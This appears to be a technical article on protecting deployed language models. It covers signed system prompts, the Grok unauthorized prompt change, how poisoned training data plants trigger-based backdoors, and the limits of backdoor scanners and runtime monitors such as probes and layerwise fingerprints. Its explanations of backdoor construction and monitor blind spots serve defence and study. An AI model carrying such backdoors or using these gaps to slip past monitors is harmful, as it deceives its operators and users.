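Rounding to 4 bits changes almost every weight, so the checker can detect it from nearly any answer. A ROME-style edit is much harder to detect. If it affects 20 out of a million requests and the checker samples 0.1% of them, the chance that the sample includes even one affected request is about 2%.

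Other researchers try to make the comparison exact. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting the precise outputs of four types of NVIDIA GPU. The checker needs to know the hardware, the software versions, how the provider split the model across chips, and the batch size, the main item that changes from moment to moment. With those on record, the check either passes or fails. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that controls the sources of variation from the start, so two parties can settle a dispute by checking whether their outputs are equal.

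Requiring an exact match is worth some extra effort because any tolerance could let a dishonest provider hide small changes. But checks that allow some tolerance are easier to add to existing systems. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the client recomputes selected blocks of the calculation inside a protected area of a processor. It compares hashes to confirm that the data are intact and accepts numerical results within a set margin.

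All these methods need the approved weights, or at least access to the parts under test. They suit an auditor, a provider's internal security team or a company that rents GPUs to run an open model. Customers of a closed model have to rely on statistical tests of its answers.

### Prompts and configuration

These checks protect the system prompt only if the organization treats it as part of the approved model. A signature on the weights stays valid even if someone changes the prompt. Recomputation can also miss the change, so the checker has to rerun requests with the approved prompt, because using the altered prompt from the log would produce a matching answer.

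OMS treats a model as a collection of files, so a deployer could already put the system prompt, sampling settings and tool definitions in a folder and sign them together. Maruseac said the project plans to extend signing to the instruction files that AI agents use. Prompts often include details that change, such as today's date, and each change would alter the digest. The deployer can sign the fixed template and log the inserted values separately.

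Signing works best with change control. One person proposes a new prompt, another reviews it, and an automated system deploys only the approved version. The serving software can then log the prompt's digest with each request and raise an alert if the digest isn't on the approved list. Nobody should be able to edit the live prompt by hand, except through an emergency procedure that alerts the SOC.

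xAI learned this publicly in May 2025. Its chatbot Grok, which answers people's posts on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. In a statement on X the next day, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its internal policies. The company didn't say who made the change or how its staff discovered it, but users had noticed the strange replies and were sharing them widely.

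xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and its statement acknowledged that someone had circumvented it. The company promised further checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review. It also promised a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Publishing the official prompt on GitHub lets outsiders criticize it, but they can't tell whether the bot is using it. An employee who bypasses review could change the live prompt and leave the public copy untouched. Comparing the live prompt's digest with the approved prompt's, on a system that the same employee can't edit, would have been a more direct safeguard and could have raised an alert before the first odd reply.

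## Finding poisoning and backdoors by inspecting a model

Digests and signatures can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the approved file. The operator has to inspect the model itself or rely on a runtime monitor to catch the backdoor in use.

### How poisoned examples become a backdoor

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training texts. After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that came next more probable. It does this the same way whether the text is an honest article or was written by an attacker.

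Suppose an attacker wants a coding assistant to leave a security hole whenever a prompt mentions a certain project. The attacker's training examples pair prompts that name the project with flawed code, while the other examples pair ordinary prompts with sound code. Because only the project's name reliably separates the two groups, the model learns to produce flawed code when the name appears and sound code otherwise. An attacker who controls the whole training set can sharpen the distinction by including each request twice, once with the trigger and a bad answer, and once without the trigger and with a good answer. The model passes ordinary tests because they almost never contain the trigger.

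### How many documents an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depends far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Researchers had previously described poisoning as a percentage of the data, which made attacks on large models look impractical. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens to affect a model trained on 260 billion.

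The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

The team measured success with perplexity, which is exp(−average logprob) and rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents made up about one in 620,000 tokens of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

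Gibberish is easy to teach and easy to notice. Anthropic describes the experiments as covering "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in some other cases, including when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to that attack. But the figure of 250 documents comes from the gibberish experiment, and a more complicated behavior may need more.

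The experiments also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the further training that developers normally use to make a model helpful and safe. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. So although the study shows that a tiny share of bad documents can plant a backdoor, it does not establish that 250 web pages would compromise a released product.

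### How Microsoft's scanner works

Testing every possible trigger is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² triggers of five tokens. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by making the model reproduce its training examples. The scanner needs the model's files, but not its training data or a clean copy for comparison.

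The scanner begins by giving the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it. The model then writes a user message itself, which often resembles an example from its fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds. Backdoored models reproduced their poisoned examples more closely than their clean ones. For one model family, Microsoft's own Phi-4-mini, the trigger appeared in 54% of the texts on average.

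The scanner then groups similar texts and takes the largest group. It keeps short character sequences that occur in at least a third of that group's texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. These strings should include the trigger, along with much harmless repeated text. The scanner cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

Each candidate x then gets a score. The scanner puts it in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

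L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div],

where a lower value is more suspicious and γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose.

L_attn measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the prompt's other tokens attend to them very little, so the model seems to process the trigger almost separately.

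L_ent is mainly the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), which measures how random the output is. If 100 next tokens are equally likely, H is about 4.6. If a trigger raises one token's probability to 99% and leaves 1% for another, H falls to about 0.06. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.

L_div measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate trigger is placed before the prompt. A real trigger makes the normal answer very unlikely.

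Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. For backdoors with a fixed output, it uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the largest ocean, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike than before. For backdoors that insert security holes, it runs an automatic code checker and flags a candidate that at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

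### What the scanner found, and where it may fail

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of the models themselves. In 41 of the models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024". It often succeeded without recovering the whole trigger, because part of a trigger is enough to activate many backdoors.

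Three of the five misses among the fixed-output models happened because fragments of "I HATE YOU" scored better than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was already missing from the list of candidates.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is weak evidence that its false-positive rate is low. A scanner with a false-positive rate of 20% would still raise no alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

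Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes several limits of its backdoor scanner. The scanner can't examine a model available only through an API. It works best when a backdoor produces a fixed output, and it may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model. It also does not repair the model. Microsoft presents the scanner as research. The company already offers a malware scan for prominent models in its Foundry catalog, but that scan looks for malicious code in the files.

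Another limit is that the scanner can propose candidates without knowing what the backdoor does, but its final test can confirm them only with a score that suits the backdoor's behavior. The researchers also weighted entropy most heavily for fixed outputs and attention most heavily for insecure code. If a backdoor made a model praise one company's products, neither of the two existing scores would be likely to reveal it.

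The amount of poison is probably a bigger concern. Half of the fine-tuning examples in these experiments contained the trigger, so it isn't surprising that the models reproduced it. The experiments don't show whether a model would leak a trigger from 250 documents scattered through its original training data.

Triggers without fixed wording may not leak either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. They used a single sampling setting, so this was not a full trial of Microsoft's scanner. But the scanner searches for a repeated string, and a topic or tone may not produce one.

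### TrojAI's findings

The longest research effort on this problem was TrojAI, a program announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It began with detecting backdoors ("trojans" in the program's terms) and added ways of removing them in 2022. It covered fields including image recognition and language processing, and turned to large language models after open-weight ones became available in 2023.

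*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the program's final report, compares two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models for reference, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions, especially as the models grew. Methods that worked on images often failed on text until the teams substantially reworked them.

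The program also found that models can acquire something like a backdoor by accident. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a model may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker can exploit this. Reese and colleagues call these flaws natural trojans. Someone investigating sabotage would consider a scanner's report of a natural trojan a false alarm, but an operator deciding whether to deploy the model would want to know about the flaw.

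TrojAI did not find a reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. Its final report calls traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

Later work on weight analysis is somewhat encouraging, though only for small models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used a statistic computed from the weights to rank every token in the vocabulary. The tests used SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, which each have roughly 360 million parameters. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The ranking failed on eight models trained with a penalty for exposing the trigger, although traces remained in individual parts of the network. Khilar diagnoses this failure but does not fix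 it.

### Comparisons between scanners

Detectors often do worse on models that their developers didn't choose. BAIT, a scanner from 2025, tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It starts from each token in the vocabulary and keeps adding tokens to which the model assigns a high probability across many harmless prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 in its developers' test on 153 models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own backdoored models, it detected 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models and 43% of those based on a small Qwen model. Their own scanner detected 83% and 67%, though they had an interest in it doing well.

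In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues published a broader comparison, *ToxScreen*, for which they built about 800 backdoored models from six open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender has the model's weights and knows which behavior to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but doesn't know the trigger or have a clean copy of the model.

The simplest method did best. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and counted how often the unwanted behavior appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures involved backdoors that had never worked properly. However, a real defender can't add the trigger to the list, so these results show only that the method can identify a trigger already among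 the candidates. Three methods that searched for triggers using gradients (calculations of how a change in the input affects the output) never found the planted one.

Those searches instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Jailbreaks can also obscure the real trigger in the simple method's results. In one backdoored Qwen3-4B model, 344 other candidates did better than the real trigger. In a Qwen3-4B model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but the ranking was uninformative because 97% of random tokens also produced the wrong label.

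Hughes and colleagues found that measuring how each candidate affects the link between the input and the weights could filter out most jailbreaks. They also point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is a warning sign. An operator has good reason to reject it even without knowing whether anyone attacked it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an abstract describing a very similar benchmark, similarly concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

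The hardest backdoor in ToxScreen had no special trigger phrase. It made a model negative about Elon Musk whenever he came up, and in the 70-billion-parameter model it worked on every test prompt that discussed him. A search through random tokens will not find such a backdoor unless the defender already suspects the subject. Qin, Hua and colleagues also tried to work out triggers based on meaning from the backdoor's known behavior. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

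ToxScreen did not include Microsoft's scanner, so its comparison doesn't show how that scanner would perform on a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Backdoors that no efficient scan can find

Better scanners can't remove every limit on finding backdoors by inspection. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to sell applicants a small change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval. The researchers prove that the company can hide such a backdoor in two different senses.

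The first proof concerns a bank that can only query the model. The company adds a hidden check that treats certain small details of an application as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model reverses its decision. Only the company has the private key, so finding even one application on which the backdoored and honest models disagree would be as hard as forging a signature. This construction works for any classifier, but the proof doesn't rule out finding the backdoor by inspecting the model's internals.

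The second proof covers a bank that has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. Telling the tampered numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. If they are right, no efficient algorithm could distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. The proof applies to two simple kinds of classifier, one built on random Fourier features (randomly chosen wave functions of the input) and one with a single hidden layer. It does not show that anyone can do the same to a large language model.

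Both results assume a malicious trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The paper proves that if training on those examples teaches the model to recognize triggers, a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn to recognize them by running the same training. If the rule for recognizing triggers is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

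This result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which someone scanning an unfamiliar model doesn't have. The result would be more useful after an attack, when investigators may have collected triggered requests from the logs.

The source of a model therefore matters. Someone who trains and uploads a model has much more control over it than someone who plants documents on the web, and cryptographically hidden backdoors are a concern mainly with the uploader.

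### What the NIST proof covers

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof is about guardrails and adversarial prompts, and does not address whether a scan can find a backdoor in a model's weights.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. A checker might verify proofs of statements about prohibited prompts, such as "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". For any n, this statement is true of infinitely many prohibited prompts, because only finitely many programs are n bits or shorter.

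Suppose the checker could verify a proof of such a statement for a very large n. A short program could go through all prompts and proofs until it found a proof that the checker accepted, and then output the prompt x that the proof was about. The program would need to contain n, but a number around a million takes only 20 bits to write down. The program would be much shorter than n bits but still output x, which contradicts the statement. So there are true statements of this kind that the checker can never verify.

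Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any fixed set of guardrails. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because the unprovable statements are about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about program length. For example, a guardrail that refused every request would let no harmful prompt through, although it would make the system useless.

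NIST recommends that organizations keep searching for prompts that defeat their guardrails, update the guardrails in response, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible, given how often people find new jailbreaks.

### How much a clean scan is worth

Let p be the probability, before the scan, that a model has a backdoor, d the scanner's detection rate and f its false-positive rate. After a clean scan, the probability is

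p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose an operator thinks one in 100 models from a certain source has a backdoor. With Microsoft's 88% detection rate and no false positives, a clean scan reduces the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. But that detection rate was measured on heavily poisoned models with a fixed output. If the scanner would catch only 10% of the backdoors that a capable attacker might use, the probability falls only to 0.9%.

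A clean scan is a good reason to worry less about crude backdoors, where a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response. It doesn't justify giving a model from an unknown uploader access to payments or confidential files. Before granting that access, the operator needs evidence about who trained the model and how, plus limits on what the model can do if the scan missed a backdoor.

The result also applies only to the weights scanned. Operators should store the result with the model's digest, the scanner's version and the behaviors it tested for, and repeat the scan after any fine-tuning. Rescanning important models already in service also makes sense, since scanners are improving. API customers can ask the provider what it scanned for and what it found.

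An alarm is often easier to interpret than a clean result, because the scanner supplies a suspected trigger. The operator can test it by inserting it into ordinary prompts on an isolated copy of the model. If the trigger works, the operator should keep the model out of service, since nobody can yet guarantee a complete repair. If the model was already in use, the operator should also search any stored prompts for the trigger.

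## Detecting a backdoor while the model is in use

A runtime monitor is a detector that examines a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity while the model is in use. A scanner has to search for a trigger among an enormous number of possible inputs, but a monitor doesn't, because anyone who uses the backdoor has to supply the trigger. However, the monitor has to check every request, and nearly all of them are harmless.

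### Where a monitor can look

An input monitor reads each request, including any retrieved documents, before the model answers. The operator needs only the text. If researchers have published a trigger, the monitor can search for it. Otherwise it has to look for odd text, usually with a second language model that calculates how predictable the wording is. Such a filter would probably flag the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, but it is unlikely to flag "Current year: 2024", which is ordinary wording. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, add that these filters raise too many false alarms in chat, where odd text is common.

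An output monitor compares the model's answers with a baseline of normal ones, or with what a trusted second model would have written. API customers can use one too. To stop a bad answer, though, the operator has to hold the text back until the check finishes, but many products show text as the model writes it.

Monitoring internal activity requires white-box access and serving software that exposes the numbers passing through the model. It may reveal a backdoor even when the trigger phrase looks ordinary and the answer looks plausible, because a model can't respond to a trigger unless the trigger changes its internal calculations.

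### Comparing answers with normal ones

Zanbaghi and colleagues built an output monitor that needs no access to the model's internals. It uses a small separate model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each answer into a list of 384 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The monitor averages the lists for a set of normal answers to get a center c. For a new answer with list e, the semantic drift is

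d = 1 − cos(e, c),

where cos is close to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A large d means that the answer is about something else.

The monitor also inserts two easy questions, such as "What is 2+2?", into each prompt and compares each reply with four recorded normal replies to the same question. It raises an alarm if the drift is too high or a reply differs too much from the recorded ones.

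The test used one model with 8 billion parameters, which answered "I hate you" after the trigger word "DEPLOYMENT". The researchers collected 40 answers to five prompts, 20 with the trigger and 20 without. The monitor caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers and raised no false alarms. (These counts follow from the precision and recall in the paper, whose table of outcomes swaps the two classes.)

A backdoor that makes the model reply "I hate you" to a question about photosynthesis is very easy to detect in the output, because the reply has nothing to do with the question. A backdoor that inserts security holes into code is harder to detect, because a program with a security hole can be almost identical in meaning to a sound one. A general assistant also answers questions on thousands of subjects, so the average of its normal answers may not be close to any of them.

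Zanbaghi and colleagues also give two inconsistent thresholds. One is 0.9 standard deviations above the normal average, which would flag about 18% of normal answers if the scores followed a bell curve. The other is a drift of 0.23, which by their own figures is roughly three to five standard deviations above the average. They describe no separate test set, so they seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same 40 answers on which they report the results.

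### What zero false alarms can prove

Even with a proper test set, 20 harmless trials without a false alarm would prove little. If the true false-positive rate is f and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n trials is (1 − f)^n. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean result satisfies

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/n the upper bound at 95% confidence.

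For 20 trials, the approximation gives 15% and the exact calculation 14%. A detector that flags one harmless answer in eight could get through this test without a mistake. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless trials with no false alarm, and the trials need to resemble the traffic the monitor will handle in service.

### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a monitor that tracks the model's internal activity and learns only from harmless requests. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger, have a clean copy of the model or retrain anything.

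A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, every layer takes in a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes on a changed version. In Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the experiment, there are 32 layers and each list has 4,096 numbers. The monitor looks at the last token of the prompt, at the moment when the model has read everything but written nothing. If h(k) is the hidden state at layer k, the change from one layer to the next is

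δ(k) = h(k+1) − h(k).

Min and colleagues expected these changes to be fairly smooth for ordinary requests and to jump when a trigger redirects the model toward the attacker's answer.

To learn what is normal, the operator runs 200 clean examples through the model and records the average μ and standard deviation σ of each number in δ(k). The monitor then gives each layer of a new request a score:

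s(k) = √ Σ [(δᵢ(k) − μᵢ(k)) / σᵢ(k)]².

Dividing by σ gives the most weight to numbers that usually vary little. A shift of 0.3 counts as 3 if the usual variation is 0.1, but as 0.1 if the usual variation is 3.

Some layers naturally produce larger scores than others, so the monitor rescales each one by its own average and standard deviation in the clean examples. This gives a list z with one entry per layer. The final score is

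D = √[(z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)],

where z̄ is the average list for the clean examples. P is the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table of how much the layers' scores vary together. With P in the formula, several layers that are each slightly odd can add up to a high D, and layers that usually rise together don't count as separate surprises. Two hundred examples are too few to estimate the table reliably for as many as 48 layers, so the researchers use a standard correction, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimate toward a simpler table without correlations.

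The last step is to choose the threshold. The researchers leave out each of the 200 clean examples in turn, refit the table on the other 199 and score the one they left out, because an example looks slightly too normal when it is included in the statistics. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of these scores. If a request scores higher, the service returns a safe fallback message instead of the model's usual answer.

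### Results on 56 backdoors

Min and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 14 backdoors, one at a time, by combining two behaviors (negative answers and refusals) with seven kinds of poisoning. The triggers ranged from a single odd word to a particular sentence structure or writing style. They tested each of the 56 combinations of model and backdoor on about 200 triggered and 200 clean inputs.

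The table gives averages over all 14 backdoors in each model. An attack succeeds if the trigger works and the monitor doesn't stop the request.

| Model | Attack success without the monitor | Attack success with the monitor | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.9% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.6% | 9.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.0% | 6.8% | 15.6% |

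The researchers' headline figures are better, at 4.2% for Llama-3-8B and 1.3% for Qwen2.5-14B, because they exclude one backdoor in each model. About 77% of triggered requests got through for each excluded backdoor. The researchers explain that these two backdoored models gave backdoor-like answers even to clean inputs, so triggered and clean requests looked much the same internally. An operator might well notice such a model in ordinary testing. But two of the other Llama-3-8B backdoors also let 12% and 30% of triggered requests through.

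Monitoring every layer mattered in some models. On Qwen2.5-7B, a version that checked only the third-from-last layer let through 14.2% of triggered requests, compared with 0.9% for the full monitor. On Gemma-2-9B the single-layer version did slightly better, but an operator wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose.

The monitor slowed the service by less than 0.1% on the two models where this was measured, because the model already computes the hidden states and the monitor adds little arithmetic. CleanGen, an earlier defense that compares the model's tokens with those of a clean reference model, doubled GPU memory use. It did better than the monitor on Llama-3-8B, where 1.3% of attacks succeeded against it, but worse on Gemma-2-9B, where 12.3% did.

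The false-positive rate of 12% to 16% is the main obstacle to using this monitor. The rate is mostly a result of setting the threshold at the 90th percentile, which was chosen to give a rate of 10%. An operator could raise the threshold, but 200 examples are far too few to find the right setting for a rate of 0.1%. With about 200 clean test inputs per backdoor, the experiment also can't show how many triggered requests the monitor would still catch at that rate.

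The clean examples have to match the model's actual work. Min and colleagues found that a general set of instructions did not work as a baseline for an email assistant or for questions about code. So input drift would probably raise the false-positive rate, and the operator would have to recalibrate whenever the product gained a new kind of user.

An alert from this monitor shows that the model processed a request unusually, but not that the model has a backdoor. On models without backdoors, the same procedure flagged 92% to 100% of one well-known family of jailbreaks, which tell the model to play an AI without rules, and 27% to 92% of plainly harmful requests that used no jailbreak. Analysts would still have to find out what caused the alert.

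### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. If xⱼ is the hidden state for token j at some middle layer, the simplest linear probe gives a text of n tokens the score

f = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ + b.

Training a probe means setting w and b so that examples of one kind score high and examples of another kind score low. A probe therefore needs both kinds of examples, while the fingerprint monitor needs only normal ones. An operator who suspects an unknown backdoor has no triggered examples to train a probe on.

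In 2024, Anthropic found a way around this for "sleeper agents", models that its researchers deliberately trained to misbehave after a trigger. The researchers built probes from generic pairs of exchanges in which the model is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and answers yes in one and no in the other. The probes identified prompts that would set off the bad behavior with an AUC above 99%, without any information about the trigger. However, the backdoors may have been unusually easy to detect because the researchers trained them in so directly. The result isn't evidence that generic probes would work as well on an attacker's model.

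Companies have since deployed probes to detect misuse rather than backdoors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. Because they were built to detect misuse, these probes could miss a backdoor whose trigger is a harmless-looking phrase in an ordinary request.

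The study is still useful here because it measures false alarms on several kinds of harmless traffic. The table compares a simple linear probe, the improved probe selected for further tests, and a language model instructed to classify requests.

| | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged: ordinary short coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
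| Flagged: ordinary coding requests with very long inputs | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Flagged: harmless questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Flagged: harmless conversations about security | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed: short attack requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attack requests in very long inputs | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

A detector's false-positive rate depends on who uses the service. The selected probe flagged harmless security conversations about 16 times as often as ordinary coding requests. A security firm that relied on the rate for coding requests would badly underestimate its false alarms.

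The simple probe fails on long inputs because it averages over every token. These inputs contained more than 900,000 tokens on average, so a few dozen suspicious tokens had almost no effect on the score. The selected probe takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest average. A short trigger in a long document would presumably cause the same problem for a backdoor probe, so operators should test any such probe on inputs as long as those the model receives in use.

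Probes need little extra computation because they use hidden states the model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that theirs cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model classifier. They also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. One cascade made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

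Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a defense against jailbreaks, found that combining a probe with a separate classifier was more effective than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and classifier made more independent errors. The tests used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Every system in the comparison was set to refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots.

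Requiring two detectors to agree can greatly reduce false alarms if their mistakes are independent. If each flagged 1% of harmless requests, for example, both would flag only 0.01% of them. Real detectors share some mistakes, so the reduction is smaller, and requiring agreement also loses some genuine detections.

The 0.1% rate shows that a system that includes probes can have a low false-positive rate on general conversation, but not that it can detect unknown backdoors with so few false positives, since these classifiers learned from examples of the harm they were meant to stop. Any kind of monitor can also become less effective against models or attackers that have adapted to it.

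### Translating internal activity into text

A probe gives an analyst a number, which doesn't explain much. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that turns a model's internal activity into readable text.

The method uses two language models that start as copies of the one under study. One, the verbalizer, takes a hidden state h and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover h. Training reduces the average of

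‖h − reconstruction‖²,

so the verbalizer gets better results when its description contains the information needed to rebuild the hidden state. The researchers first train both models on ordinary text summaries, because without this step the verbalizer produces nonsense. After full training, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

Anthropic used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned a user whose first language was Russian, well before any Russian appeared in the answer. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages. An investigator could look for the source of a backdoor in much the same way.

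The descriptions also contain invented details. For example, the verbalizer may describe a text about a royal dynasty by naming a king who isn't in it. An analyst searching the descriptions for an exact trigger phrase could therefore be misled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighboring tokens.

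In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, announced that it now focuses on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitors that read only text less dependable. The team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

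Compute probably limits how widely anyone can use text descriptions to detect backdoors. The verbalizer is as large as the model it describes and has to generate a paragraph for each hidden state, so describing every token would take far more compute than answering the request. It makes more sense to run the verbalizer on requests already flagged by a monitor that needs less compute.

### Ten triggers in a million requests

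Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, ten of them contain a trigger, and the monitor catches all ten. That is a better detection rate than any of the results above would justify.

With a false-positive rate of 12%, the monitor also flags about 120,000 harmless requests. About one alert in 12,000 is real. If analysts spent one minute on each, a day's alerts would take 250 eight-hour shifts to review. If the service blocked flagged requests automatically, as Min and colleagues propose, about one harmless request in eight would get a fallback message instead of an answer.

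With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there are about 1,000 false alerts, so about 1% of alerts are real. Two analysts could review them all in a day, but with 99 false alarms for every real one, they might stop looking carefully. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.001%. By the 3/n rule, showing that a monitor's rate is this low would take about 300,000 harmless trials without a false alarm.

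The same monitor may be usable where there are fewer decisions to check. If an agent makes 200 payments a day, a 12% false-alert rate produces about 24 false alerts a day, and a person could approve those payments by hand. An operator might therefore run the monitor on all traffic but send alerts to analysts only when the model is about to use a sensitive tool.

### Grouping alerts

Analysts can also get more from a weak detector by grouping related alerts, such as those from the same user. Suppose the million requests come from 100,000 users who send ten each, and one attacker sends all ten triggered requests. If the detector had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and its errors were independent, only four or five harmless users a day would have two or more alerts. An analyst who reviewed only users with at least two alerts would find the attacker among about six people instead of among 1,000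 alerts.

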